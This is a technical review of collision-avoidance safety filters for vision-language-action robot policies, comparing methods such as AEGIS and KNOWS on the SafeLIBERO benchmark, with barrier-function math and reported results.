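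From then on, the program checks the base policy's action at every control step. The correction takes 0.356 milliseconds on average, about 1/47 of the base policy's computation time and well within the 50 milliseconds between commands. That figure evidently excludes the vision-language model's running time, since in the published algorithm AEGIS computes the obstacle's ellipsoid before the control loop begins. The filter is fast partly because it does not update the bottle's position. If someone moves the bottle during the task, the ellipsoid stays where the bottle was.

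### How AEGIS does on SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues built their benchmark, SafeLIBERO, from the four suites of LIBERO. Spatial tasks vary the layout of the table, Object tasks vary the thing to pick up, Goal tasks vary what to do with it, and Long tasks chain two steps, such as putting two mugs on two plates. SafeLIBERO takes four tasks from each suite and adds an obstacle, which may be a moka pot, a storage box, a milk carton, a wine bottle, a mug or a book. The obstacle is close to the target object at Level I, and farther away and blocking the path at Level II. This gives 32 scenarios, each with 50 slightly different arrangements, for a total of 1,600 episodes. Park and colleagues later added a Level III with moving obstacles, which requires a filter to update the obstacle's position at every step.

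The code published with *SafeLIBERO* picks out one active obstacle in the workspace and records a collision only when that obstacle has moved by more than a millimetre. Knocking over something else does not count, and neither does leaning on a heavy pot without shifting it. A collision does not end the episode, so the same episode can count as both a task success and a collision.

Hu and colleagues let the gripper move in any direction but not rotate, to isolate collision avoidance. They applied the same restriction to the unfiltered policies. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, reran AEGIS with the full set of actions to compare it with their own filter. They also gave AEGIS the identity of the obstacle, ran the controller at 100 commands a second, changed the success criteria slightly and examined all contacts in the simulation. Each cell in the table gives the collision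 avoidance rate and then the task success rate. The first two columns of results come from Hu and colleagues and the last two from Wilkinson and colleagues.

| Suite | No rotation: π0.5 alone | No rotation: with AEGIS | Full actions: π0.5 alone | Full actions: with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3%, 59.8% | 75.5%, 73.3% | 20.8%, 57.8% | 70.5%, 73.8% |
| Goal | 23.8%, 54.3% | 81.5%, 75.3% | 27.8%, 49.8% | 88.2%, 85.2% |
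| Object | 23.0%, 53.8% | 74.8%, 80.3% | 26.8%, 49.5% | 73.5%, 68.2% |
| Long | 12.8%, 35.8% | 79.6%, 43.8% | 17.0%, 39.5% | 59.8%, 45.0% |
| All | 18.7%, 50.9% | 77.9%, 68.1% | 23.1%, 49.1% | 73.0%, 68.1% |

A second test, by a competing group, supports the main result. π0.5 hits the obstacle in about four out of five episodes without a filter and about one in four with AEGIS. Hu and colleagues expected that letting the gripper rotate might greatly increase task success, since it could then turn to fit through narrow gaps. The overall success rate is the same in both experiments, though the other changes to the protocol could be hiding a gain.

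With full actions, results are weakest on the Long suite. The collision avoidance rate is 20 percentage points lower than in the restricted setting, and the gain in task success is small enough to be due to chance. Only 26% of episodes ended in success without a collision. A robot that handles two objects in one episode must pass near the obstacle several times, and English and colleagues suggest that each correction pushes the policy a little farther from the motions it learned.

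The filter makes the policy succeed more often, even though it interferes with the policy's actions. Hu and colleagues explain that an obstacle the robot has knocked over often falls on the target or hides it, which makes the task impossible. The results by level in English and colleagues fit this explanation, and their averages for AEGIS match the original ones exactly. On Object tasks at Level I, where the obstacle stands next to the target, AEGIS raised success from 36.5% to 84%. At Level II, it raised success only from 71% to 76.5%. On two of the Level I tasks, the unfiltered policy avoided no collisions and succeeded in 6% and 0% of episodes, and AEGIS raised these rates to 92% and 74%.

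So the gain in success depends considerably on where the benchmark puts its obstacles. This may be partly why AEGIS lowered task success in the SafeDojo experiments, although the base policy also differed. Hu and colleagues measured a collision avoidance rate of 15.1% for OpenVLA-OFT without a filter, while the unfiltered rate in the SafeDojo experiments was 63.9% for a policy of the same name. Differences in how each team adapted the policy could explain this, but in any case rates from different papers should not be compared, even when both used SafeLIBERO. Hu and colleagues also report a gain in task success of nearly 10%, presumably from a different setting than the one in the table, where the gain is 17 percentage points.

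### A theorem and the collisions that remain

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not collide with the obstacle under certain conditions, so the proof is consistent with AEGIS having a collision in 22% of its episodes. The proof assumes that AEGIS has assessed the danger correctly and cleaned the points precisely, that each ellipsoid completely encloses the real object, that the gripper starts at a safe distance, and that it moves as commanded. It covers only the gripper and one obstacle.

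Hu and colleagues blame most of the remaining collisions on perception. The vision-language model may name the wrong object, or the detector may box the wrong part of the image. The cleaning step can also remove real parts of the obstacle. For a wine bottle, the 20% of points it discards as farthest from the centre are mainly the top of the neck and the base, so the ellipsoid AEGIS fits to the rest may leave the neck sticking out. They also plot $h$ during sample episodes from each suite, and it stays positive throughout. This confirms that the program enforces its constraint. But $h$ is the gap between two estimated shapes, so it would also stay positive if the ellipsoid surrounded the wrong object.

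Perception errors cannot explain every collision, however. In the test by Wilkinson and colleagues, 27% of episodes contained a collision even though AEGIS always had the correct obstacle label. AEGIS could still have made errors in locating the obstacle or fitting the ellipsoid in those episodes. But English and colleagues took obstacle positions from the simulator and still recorded a collision in 17% of episodes. Their method, like AEGIS, protects only the gripper, so other parts of the robot can hit an obstacle even when its position is known.

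The first of these is the rest of the arm. Hu and colleagues note that the second-to-last link can swing into an obstacle while the gripper stays clear of it. English and colleagues found the same problem on a task where the obstacle forces the joints to bend much farther than usual.

An object the robot is holding can also cause a collision. A carton of milk, for example, hangs below the gripper and can hit an obstacle before the gripper does. Wilkinson and colleagues tested their whole-arm filter with and without accounting for the held object. Including the object raised the collision avoidance rate from 76.7% to 91.2% overall, and from 69% to 94% on the Long suite. Without it, the filter did only slightly better than AEGIS, which achieved 73% by protecting the gripper alone. In SafeLIBERO at least, protecting the held object therefore seems to matter more than protecting the rest of the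 arm, though Wilkinson and colleagues note that the benchmark does not fully test whole-body protection.

Their filter keeps the quadratic program but replaces the ellipsoids. It divides the space around the arm into small cells and uses depth sensors to mark the occupied ones. It then computes $h$ over all the free space at once by solving Poisson's equation,

$$\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial y^2} + \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial z^2} = f \quad \text{with } f < 0,$$

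with $h = 0$ on every obstacle surface. The solution is positive everywhere in the free space and smooth enough to have a gradient. Points spread over the surface of the arm and the held object each contribute one constraint on the joint velocities. Between two neighbouring points a corner of the bottle might still touch the arm, so the method enlarges the obstacles by the spacing of the points.

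This protects much more of the robot but takes more computation, 8.5 milliseconds per update in the paper's test with 679 points. To reach that speed, the method uses three-centimetre grid cells in most of the workspace and one-centimetre cells only around the task. Using one-centimetre cells everywhere would take 262 milliseconds.

The full-body filter had collisions in 9% of episodes, compared with 27% for AEGIS, but it completed about the same share of tasks without a collision (52.1% against 54.4%). Its task success over all episodes was lower, at 55.5% against 68.1%. On the Object suite it was 39%, below the unfiltered policy's 49.5%. Wilkinson and colleagues describe failures in which the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. In others, the robot was holding something and needed a longer plan to get past an obstacle, but every short-term move the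 policy proposed was unsafe. Those episodes end much like the deadlock in front of the bottle. For a robot that works beside people, reducing collisions by two thirds probably still justifies finishing fewer tasks.

The last condition, that the gripper moves as commanded, is harder to check. AEGIS treats the arm as something that takes on any commanded velocity at once, whereas a real arm has mass and its motors lag. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system at least stays inside a somewhat larger set than the original safe one. With the constants of AEGIS it is easy to see how much larger. Suppose the arm drifts towards the bottle 2 cm a second faster than commanded. The condition then guarantees only

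$$\dot h \ge -10h - 0.02,$$

so $h$ can sink to −0.002, which is 2 mm past the boundary. An extra margin of 2 mm would absorb that, provided the engineer knows how large the drift can be.

Wilkinson and colleagues saw a more violent version in simulation. The simulator computes contact from simplified shapes that sometimes extend beyond the visible object. When the arm touched one of these invisible edges, the contact forces disturbed its velocity, and the error could carry it into the visible object. They regard this as an artefact of the simulator, but a real arm that brushed against an unseen cable would have much the same problem.

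### When no action is permitted

The proof also assumes that the quadratic program has a solution. It always has one near a stationary bottle, as long as the gripper starts in the safe set and its velocity follows the command. A zero command leaves $h$ unchanged, and $\dot h = 0$ meets the barrier condition whenever $h$ is not negative, so the filter can always stop the gripper, even between several obstacles.

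A moving obstacle can leave the filter with no safe command. Suppose a hand approaches the gripper at 0.5 metres a second and the gripper can retreat at no more than 0.2, so the gap closes at 0.3 or more. With $\alpha(h) = 10h$, the condition allows that closing speed only if the gap is at least 3 cm. Once the hand is closer, no available command satisfies the constraint, and contact follows within a tenth of a second. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding a fast obstacle can require more speed than the joints have, and that their filter's map of occupied cells lags behind the obstacle. On a real arm, their filter kept $h$ positive during two pick-and-place runs in which a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way. The method can therefore work at ordinary speeds, but two runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

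A perception error can have the same effect in a still scene. If the fitted ellipsoid is so large that the gripper starts 3 cm inside it, the condition requires the gripper to back away at 0.3 metres a second, which the arm again cannot do. This is more likely with hollow or curved objects, since an ellipsoid around a mug with a handle contains a lot of empty space.

Heavier or faster robots pose a further problem because a command of zero does not stop them immediately. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, point out that safety constraints can conflict with motor limits, leaving the program without a solution. They derive tests that show in advance where a solution exists, but only for linear systems with linear safety limits, which excludes an arm near a bottle.

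Ames and colleagues describe a remedy that does not need linearity. Choose an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, and give each state the smallest clearance that the robot would have during that manoeuvre:

$$h(x) = \inf_{\tau \ge 0} \rho\big(\phi_\beta(\tau, x)\big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the clearance and $\phi_\beta(\tau, x)$ is the state the robot reaches after braking for a time $\tau$ from state $x$. For a gripper at distance $d$ moving straight towards the bottle at speed $v$, with maximum deceleration $b$, this gives $h = d - v^2/2b$. A gripper moving too fast to stop in time then counts as unsafe before it gets close to the bottle, and braking is a permitted action from every remaining safe state. The drawback is a smaller safe set. For an arm with many joints, the computer also has to simulate the braking manoeuvre and work out how $h$ changes with each part of the state, which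 becomes hard as the number of joints grows.

Some filters add a slack variable, a number that lets the program break a constraint in return for a penalty. In the programs of Ames and colleagues and of Wilkinson and colleagues, the slack applies to progress on the task, so the arm may fall behind the policy's path but must still avoid the obstacle. This doesn't help with the approaching hand, because there the safety constraint itself is impossible to meet. An engineer can add slack to that constraint too, and the program will then return the command that breaks it least, but without any guarantee. Another option is a separate rule for when the program finds no solution. Stopping the arm is the obvious choice, but if the hand is still approaching, a stopped gripper is no longer backing away at the 0.2 metres a second it could have managed.

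## Deciding which objects are obstacles

A robot has to touch a bowl to fetch it. If the filter treats the bowl as an obstacle, the gripper stops at the rim and the robot can't finish the task. The filter therefore needs to distinguish the objects the robot may touch from those it must avoid.

That division changes during the task. Once the gripper closes on the bowl, the bowl moves with the arm and can hit the bottle. A plate that the arm had to avoid on its way to the bowl becomes the place to put the bowl down. The robot's arm also appears in the camera images, and if the filter counts it as an obstacle, the robot swerves to avoid itself. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore discard every depth reading close to the arm's computed surface, with an extra 2 cm for sensor noise and the arm's motion during a scan. They also use an object detector to draw boxes around the pick-up object and its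 destination, then clear those boxes from their map of occupied space. This presumably also removes any obstacle that stands partly inside one of the boxes.

AEGIS lists only one obstacle, so the robot may knock over anything else. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer list by running an AEGIS-type filter on SafeLIBERO, first with the one designated obstacle and then with every object the robot did not need to touch for the task. An episode was safe if none of those objects moved by more than a centimetre. The longer list raised the share of safe episodes from 72.9% to 82.8%, but lowered the share that were both safe and successful from 55.6% to 46.3%. The simulator identified the target, the destination and their supports, so the drop was not caused by the filter mistaking one of them for an obstacle.

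The task success rate, which includes unsafe successes, fell from 63.7% to 50.6% when the list of ellipsoids grew. The shapes probably caused the drop, since the rate was between 60% and 65% in three versions with the same long list but closer-fitting shapes. The best of the three also protected the whole arm and the held object, and kept 97.4% of episodes safe.

### A list made once

AEGIS runs its vision-language model only before the arm moves, because the model is too slow to run between commands. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) timed a similar pipeline on a laptop's integrated graphics processor. Naming the hazard took 1,146 milliseconds, and finding it in two camera images took another 458. During those 1.6 seconds, an arm running at 20 commands a second would carry out 32 commands.

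The delay does no harm when nothing in the scene moves. Agarwal tested the effect of motion by moving the obstacle in SafeLIBERO scenes at 5 cm/s and comparing AEGIS with a filter that tracks the obstacle. Each cell gives the share of episodes with a collision, then the share completed without one.

| Obstacle's motion | π0.5 alone | AEGIS | Filter with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5%, 14.7% | 22.8%, 51.6% | 21.2%, 52.4% |
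| Moves 5 cm and stops | 72.8%, 23.9% | 42.5%, 39.4% | 25.3%, 44.1% |
| Moves 15 cm and stops | 53.0%, 39.6% | 40.2%, 37.5% | 24.5%, 49.0% |
| Moves 30 cm and stops | 46.0%, 42.2% | 29.2%, 46.6% | 22.4%, 56.4% |
| Back and forth over 30 cm | 59.6%, 37.2% | 41.7%, 43.9% | 36.5%, 51.9% |
| Circle of 2.5 cm radius | 78.9%, 18.6% | 38.1%, 50.3% | 33.7%, 48.7% |

The unfiltered policy has fewer collisions when the obstacle moves, because the obstacle often moves out of the arm's way. Each filter's reduction in the collision rate is therefore a better measure than the rate itself. AEGIS lowers the rate by 61 percentage points when the obstacle is stationary, but by only 30 when it moves 5 cm. The filter with tracking lowers it by 62 and 47 points, respectively. That filter also protects the wrist and forearm, but this can hardly explain its advantage with a moving obstacle, because the two filters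 do about equally well with a stationary one.

If obstacles are identified only once, at the start, a mistake can also last the whole episode. In six of 624 episodes, the vision-language model in Agarwal's pipeline produced the same plausible but incorrect name, so the filter protected the wrong object. The average collision rate was the same as with the correct name, so the error is not visible in it.

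### Reading the target from the policy

Park and colleagues' filter, KNOWS, infers the obstacles from the policy itself. At every control step, it estimates which object the policy is about to approach and treats everything else as an obstacle, so the obstacles can change when the robot switches from approaching a bowl to approaching a plate.

The estimate comes from the policy's attention. π0.5 is a transformer, a type of network that divides each image into a grid of patches and represents patches, words and future actions as tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes weights that determine how much one token draws on the others. For a single head, the weights from the action tokens to the image patches are

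$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{\text{act}}K_{\text{vis}}^\top}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where the network computes the vectors in $Q_{\text{act}}$ from the action tokens and those in $K_{\text{vis}}$ from the patches, and $d$ is their length. Park and colleagues found a few heads whose weights concentrate on the object that the arm is going to approach. KNOWS uses just one of them.

Fast implementations of attention never store these weights, and switching to a slower one would delay the policy too much. KNOWS instead saves the inputs to the attention layers and, once the policy has finished, recomputes the one attention map it needs. This takes 0.8 milliseconds.

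KNOWS then adds up the attention on each object over recent frames and divides by the object's area in the image. Writing $A_s(p)$ for the weight on patch $p$ in frame $s$, $M_i$ for the patches that object $i$ covers and $W$ for the number of frames, the attention density is in essence

$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t}\ \sum_{p\in M_i} A_s(p).$$

Dividing by the number of patches keeps large objects from being picked just because of their size. Suppose a plate covers 40 patches and receives 20% of the attention, while the bowl covers 10 and receives 15%. The plate receives more attention in total, but the bowl receives three times as much per patch, so KNOWS would pick the bowl.

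When two objects have nearly equal densities, it is harder to tell which one to exempt. If the filter exempts the wrong object, the robot may knock it over, and if the filter exempts neither, the robot has to wait. Waiting is usually less harmful, so it makes sense to keep both on the obstacle list until their densities differ clearly.

Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a filter that gets the target from the simulator at the start of the episode and keeps that assignment. This filter represents a vision-language model that runs once and never misidentifies anything, which no real system can match. On the static levels of SafeLIBERO, the two performed comparably overall, although KNOWS did worse on the Long suite. Tasks in that suite require the robot to handle two objects in turn, and the attention may not always switch between them in time. On the added level with moving obstacles,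 KNOWS did better by 43% on average.

This comparison shows the value of updating the list, but it is weaker evidence for using attention as the source. A filter that took the target's name from the instruction and tracked every object would also keep the list up to date. The hard part would be working out which step of a longer task the robot has reached, and attention may help with that.

### How much of KNOWS is training-free

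KNOWS is not strictly training-free because its segmentation model is fine-tuned, although Park and colleagues used no safety labels and elsewhere call this component off-the-shelf. If the model misses an object in a new kitchen, that object never gets onto the obstacle list, and someone may have to label more images and train the model again.

The choice of head may not carry over to another policy either. Park and colleagues expect the method to work for other transformer-based policies without changes to their architecture. But *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.7, differ in how much the instruction affects the action and in which parts of the network it does so. An engineer would at least have to search for a suitable head in each model. *GuidedVLA* (2026) reports that action attention often spreads over irrelevant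 background, and it trains one head to find the relevant object. This gives a more dependable signal but requires changing the policy.

Park and colleagues are careful about what their barrier proves. For each obstacle, it measures the gap between the gripper's ellipsoid and the obstacle's along one direction $n$:

$$h(n) = n^\top(c_R-c_O) - r_R(n) - r_O(n),$$

where $c_R$ and $c_O$ are the centres and $r_R(n)$ and $r_O(n)$ are the half-widths in that direction. They call this a practical safety margin and not a formal certificate, because the original test also fixes the position of a plane between the two ellipsoids. On this point they seem too modest. If the gap along any direction is positive, a plane fits into it and the ellipsoids cannot overlap. The guarantee fails for other reasons. The program uses a linear approximation of $h$, ignores the obstacle's motion during the step, and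 relies on a separate controller to carry out the corrected movement. At 5 cm a second an obstacle travels only 2.5 mm per step, but a hand moving ten times as fast travels 2.5 cm.

### When the policy reaches for the wrong object

KNOWS exempts the object that the policy is about to approach, which may not be the one the user asked for. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object in five LIBERO tasks and left the instruction unchanged. π0.5 first closed its gripper on the requested object in only 42 of 200 episodes. It usually went to where that object had stood during training.

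Suppose the instruction asks for the soup, but a pack of butter now stands in the soup's old place. If the policy's attention is on the butter, KNOWS exempts the butter and lets the robot grab it. KNOWS protects the butter, stopping the arm in front of it, if the attention is on the soup. A filter that took its target from the instruction would always protect the butter. By relying on the policy's own attention instead, KNOWS loses an independent check on the policy's mistakes.

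It is hard to predict where the attention would be in such a case. *VLA-Trace* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of attention. Attention from words to image patches shows how the model links the instruction to the picture, and attention between action tokens and patches shows which regions the model uses to compute the motion. In experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues, π0.5's word attention followed the moved object, even though the arm mostly did not. Its action attention, the kind that KNOWS uses, concentrated near the gripper and weakened as the distance to the object grew.

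Blocking the direct connection from the instruction to the action tokens left only the route through the image. This raised the number of correct reaches from 29 to 64 of 200, by a stricter count that excluded possible coincidences. The action attention on the moved object hardly changed, so the arm can go somewhere else without a matching change in attention. A single well-chosen head may be more reliable than the plotted attention. SafeLIBERO probably does little to test for this mismatch, because it adds obstacles to familiar tasks.

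Park and colleagues' own data suggest that the signal is weaker in episodes where the policy goes on to fail. They recorded one attention head during 80 episodes from the Long suite, of which 44 succeeded, without using it for control. Early in the episode, the attention density on the target separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen success had a higher density than a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time. The AUC for the destination, which was not yet relevant, was 0.55, close to chance. Park and colleagues see this as a useful warning signal, and expect better policies to give better filters. It also means that the filter is more likely to exempt the wrong object when the policy is already likely to fail.

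Other ways of looking inside a policy have similar problems. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, to look for the instructed object in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. According to a summary by Zhang, Li and colleagues, the object's identity can remain readable while the arm reaches for something else. *STAR* (2026) makes the activations that produce the motion more sensitive to the target object, and finds that attention on the object barely changes.

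Hidden features can also provide estimates of where objects are. *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026) mentions ProbeAct, a method that uses such estimates to recover from failures. As the paper's title indicates, an estimate that is accurate in ordinary episodes may still respond weakly when only the object's position changes. A filter for moving obstacles needs estimates that respond strongly to such changes, so a separate tracker that uses camera images seems safer for now.

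### Keeping up with moving obstacles

KNOWS adds 49.3 milliseconds to each control step:

| Component | Time per step |
|---|---|
| Outlining the objects in the image | 19.3 ms |
| Computing their positions from depth | 9.1 ms |
| Identifying the target | 9.4 ms |
| Solving the quadratic program | 11.4 ms |

This just fits into the 50 milliseconds between commands, but the policy also takes 243 milliseconds to produce a chunk, or about 30 for each of the eight actions that the robot uses. Park and colleagues conclude that the system keeps up its 20 commands a second. That is possible only if the policy and the filter run at the same time, because running them in sequence would take about 80 milliseconds per command. On Agarwal's laptop, the arm waits 177 milliseconds at the end of every chunk if the program requests the next chunk only then.

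To save time, KNOWS fits each obstacle's ellipsoid once and then moves only its centre. Agarwal's results suggest that this is also safer than fitting a new ellipsoid each time. When the obstacle was stationary, repeatedly detecting and refitting it raised the collision rate by 8.8 percentage points over a single fit, because the estimated shape kept changing from frame to frame. When the obstacle moved 30 cm, refitting did no better than leaving the ellipsoid at the starting position. Agarwal's program rejected any new detection more than 5 cm from the last accepted one, which protects against jumping to another object but also discards correct detections after a large movement.

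Agarwal's own tracker uses optical flow, which follows small patterns of pixels from one image to the next. It selects points on the obstacle at the start, takes their median shift in the image and converts that into a new position for the ellipsoid. An update takes 3.1 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, about 1/148 of the time a new detection takes. The tracker assumes the obstacle stays at the same height and does not turn much, so it suits a bottle sliding across the table better than one that somebody picks up and tilts.

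The tracker does not need to update very often if the obstacle is slow. Collision rates stayed between 22.8% and 24.8% whether it ran at every command or only at every twentieth command. When it ran at every eightieth command, the rate was 30%, about the same as without tracking. The robot receives twenty commands a second, and this obstacle moves 5 cm in that time. A hand moving at half a metre a second covers the same distance in two commands, so these results do not show that slow updates are enough near people.

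Tracking can also leave the quadratic program without a solution, for instance when a corrected position suddenly places the obstacle too close to the gripper. KNOWS then commands the arm to stop. Agarwal's filter logs the event and carries out the policy's original action, which leaves the robot unprotected when contact may be near.

Agarwal tested the filter on a real arm with an obstacle that a person moved by hand, running 16 episodes with the filter and 16 without. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 episodes with the filter and 11 without, and completed the task in 11 with the filter and 13 without. This is too few episodes for a precise estimate, but they show that the tracking can work outside a simulator.

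### Occlusion and depth errors

A tracker can follow only objects that the cameras capture. The arm regularly blocks the camera's view of the table, and Park and colleagues report that their tracker can confuse objects under heavy occlusion. Wilkinson and colleagues combine two laser scanners with two stereo cameras, so when the arm blocks one sensor's view, the others can still detect an obstacle there. But even in simulation, their system could not protect against obstacles that no sensor had detected.

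Without depth, it is hard to tell whether an arm is touching an obstacle or passing in front of it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes filters that learn to judge safety from camera images. They fail mainly when the arm and an obstacle overlap in the image.

Depth sensors often measure the surface behind glass instead of the glass itself, so the wine bottle would be harder to locate in a real kitchen than in SafeLIBERO. *From Transparent Labware Segmentation to Collision Avoidance* (2026) presents a system that locates laboratory glassware, with errors mainly along the depth axis. The system enlarges the protected volume around each object to cover these errors, and a real arm reached its goal without contact in 93.3% of trials. Processing took 74 milliseconds per image, longer than the interval between commands in LIBERO.

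In Agarwal's tests with a stationary obstacle, the ellipsoid still provided 92% of the reduction in collisions when shifted by 2.5 cm, and 73% when shifted by 5 cm. The fitted centre was usually off by about 2 cm, so position errors alone should reduce protection only slightly. Size and shape matter too, since replacing the whole estimate with exact data from the simulator lowered the collision rate from 25.2% to 14.4%.

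For the obstacle that moved 30 cm, using its exact shape and motion lowered the collision rate only from 22.4% to 18.4%, so most of the remaining collisions must have causes other than perception. Some may occur because the filter's constraint has no term for the obstacle's velocity. Others may involve the elbow or upper arm, which the filter leaves unprotected because Agarwal put no ellipsoids on them.

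Errors in the camera's estimated position also put obstacles in the wrong place. *Low-Latency Mapless ESDF Queries for MAV Reactive Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested this with simulated drones in forests. Removing the noise from the depth images changed collision rates by less than two percentage points, whereas errors in the drone's estimate of its own position had a much larger effect. With position errors of about 4 cm, a safety margin that grew with the uncertainty reduced the collision rate among branches from 38.2% to 21.1%. This is less of a problem for a robot arm bolted to a table, but knocking the camera out of alignment would still shift every obstacle on the list.

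## Correcting a motion while the policy generates it

A filter that checks one action at a time, as AEGIS does, acts late even if it locates every obstacle correctly. When a policy generates action chunks by denoising, a safety layer can intervene earlier by changing the chunk between denoising steps.

### What an early correction can change

The unfinished chunk predicts where the gripper will go. At AEGIS's top speed, ten actions cover 10 cm, so a safety layer can detect that the last action ends too close to the bottle while the gripper is still well away from it. The layer can then change each of the earlier actions a little instead of changing the last one a lot. The next denoising step starts from the corrected chunk, so the network may also adjust the rest of the motion to fit the correction.

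Whether it does depends on what the network has learned. At flow time $\tau$, the predicted velocity implies an estimate of the finished chunk, $\hat A = A^\tau - \tau v_\theta$. Putting this into the denoising update gives

$$A^{\tau-\delta} = \hat A + \Big(1 - \frac{\delta}{\tau}\Big)\big(A^\tau - \hat A\big),$$

so each step moves the chunk a fraction $\delta/\tau$ of the way towards the current estimate. Suppose the policy takes ten steps, and at $\tau = 0.5$ a safety layer shifts part of the path 1 cm away from the bottle. If the network's estimate stays where it was, the shift shrinks to 0.8 cm after the next step, then to 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and finally zero. The finished motion is the same as if nobody had intervened.

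The correction lasts only if the shifted chunk changes the network's estimate, for example because the chunk now looks more like the demonstrations that passed the obstacle on the left. An early correction can therefore steer the policy towards a route it has already learned, but it probably can't help much if the policy has learned only one route.

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) argue in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* that a correction disturbs the model least early in generation, when the noise level is high and the model has settled only the coarse shape of its output. But the forecast of the finished chunk is also least accurate then, so a layer that corrects early may be acting to prevent a collision that the chunk would never have caused.

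### Soft guidance

One way to intervene is to give every chunk a cost that rises near obstacles, and to push the chunk down the slope of that cost at each denoising step. Song, Le and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGuide*, steer two VLAs this way, GR00T N1.6 in simulation and π0.5 on a real arm. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the cost, their update is

$$A^{\tau-\delta} = A^\tau - \delta\Big(v_\theta(A^\tau,\tau,o) + \lambda\,\operatorname{clip}\big(\nabla_{A^\tau} \mathcal{L},\, c\big)\Big),$$

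where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push and the clipping stops the gradient from growing beyond a limit $c$. They compute the cost from the estimate $\hat A$, because the noisy chunk is a poor guide to where the robot will go. A model of the robot converts $\hat A$ into the future positions of a few chosen points on its body. For a point at distance $D$ from the nearest obstacle surface, the cost is

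$$\mathcal{L} = -\log D .$$

The slope of this function is $1/D$, so the push doubles each time the distance halves. The push acts only within a set range, 15 cm in the pick-and-place tasks.

If the gripper's edge is 3.4 cm from the bottle and the next three actions in the chunk each move it 1 cm straight towards the bottle, the predicted distances are 2.4, 1.4 and 0.4 cm. The first action affects all three distances, so the slope of the total cost with respect to that action is $1/2.4 + 1/1.4 + 1/0.4 = 3.63$ per centimetre. The slope is 3.21 for the second action and 2.5 for the third. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, measured in centimetres, a single push shortens the three actions by 0.18, 0.16 and 0.13 cm, which widens the final gap from 0.4 to 0.87 cm. To keep the arithmetic short, this example applies the push directly to the estimated chunk, without clipping.

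This gap is too small for an engineer who wanted at least 1 cm. Doubling $\lambda$ gives 1.33 cm, which is more than necessary and might keep the gripper from reaching a bowl beside the bottle. The engineer can't specify exactly 1 cm, and a $\lambda$ that suits one scene may be too weak or too strong in the next. Song and colleagues say that the method gives no strict guarantee and that someone has to set the strength by hand.

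The collision-avoidance tests used simulated kitchens, with exact depth and object positions from the simulator. An episode counted as safe if the robot's body never hit the fixed furniture. On a task that required turning a sink's spout, unguided GR00T was safe in 8% of 50 episodes and succeeded in 76%. Guiding a single point on the gripper raised the share of safe episodes only to 14%, presumably because other parts of the arm caused most of the collisions. Guiding five points spread over the robot raised it to 62%, but task success fell to 66%.

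Noise in the depth image had a similar effect. As Song and colleagues increased it, the safe share rose from 48% to 74%, but task success fell from 72% to 48%. They explain that the noise makes obstacles look bigger.

The cost also produces no push for a predicted point that has already entered the bottle, because the logarithm of a distance is defined only outside an obstacle. Song and colleagues assume that this rarely happens. Points earlier on the path still produce a push, but if the robot moves fast towards a thin object, few of them may be close enough to have much effect.

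### Hard correction

English and colleagues solve for the smallest change to the chunk that satisfies a constraint. After each denoising step they add up the chunk's velocities to predict the gripper's positions $p_1, \dots, p_H$. They model the gripper as an ellipsoid and each obstacle as a sphere, and $h_j$ is the clearance at position $p_j$ minus the margin of 1 cm. They then require

$$h_j \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_{j-1}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, H,$$

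which is the barrier condition for separate time steps. With their value $\gamma = 0.9$, a single action may use up at most 90% of the clearance that is left. AEGIS allows only about half per command, so the earlier intervention comes from looking ahead and not from a stricter limit.

If the chunk breaks any of these constraints, the program solves

$$\Delta A^* = \arg\min_{\Delta A}\|\Delta A\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h_j(A+\Delta A) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_{j-1}(A+\Delta A) \ \text{ for all } j,$$

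adds $\Delta A^*$ to the chunk and passes the result to the next denoising step. Only the gripper's three velocity components may change, so for ten actions there are 30 unknowns and ten constraints per obstacle. The constraints are curved, because distance is not a linear function of position, and the solver replaces them with linear approximations over and over until the answer settles. English and colleagues report that this takes less than a millisecond.

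In the bottle example, the margin leaves 2.4 cm of usable clearance at the start, and the three actions would reduce $h$ to 1.4, 0.4 and −0.6. With $\gamma = 1$, the positions only have to stay outside the margin, so the three actions together must be 0.6 cm shorter. Shortening one action by the full 0.6 cm gives a sum of squared changes of $0.6^2 = 0.36$, whereas shortening each by 0.2 cm gives $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so the program shortens every action to 0.8 cm. The gripper ends 1 cm from the glass. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the actions become 0.78, 0.78 and 0.76 cm, and the final gap is 1.08 cm. A filter that applied the $\gamma = 0.9$ condition to one action at a time would leave the first two unchanged and cut the third to 0.36 cm.

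Everything in the example lies on one line, so the program can only slow the gripper down. In three dimensions it can also bend the path, and the next denoising step may bend it further. The forecast covers only the current chunk, so a gripper that stops just outside the margin satisfies every constraint, even though the next chunk has to start from there.

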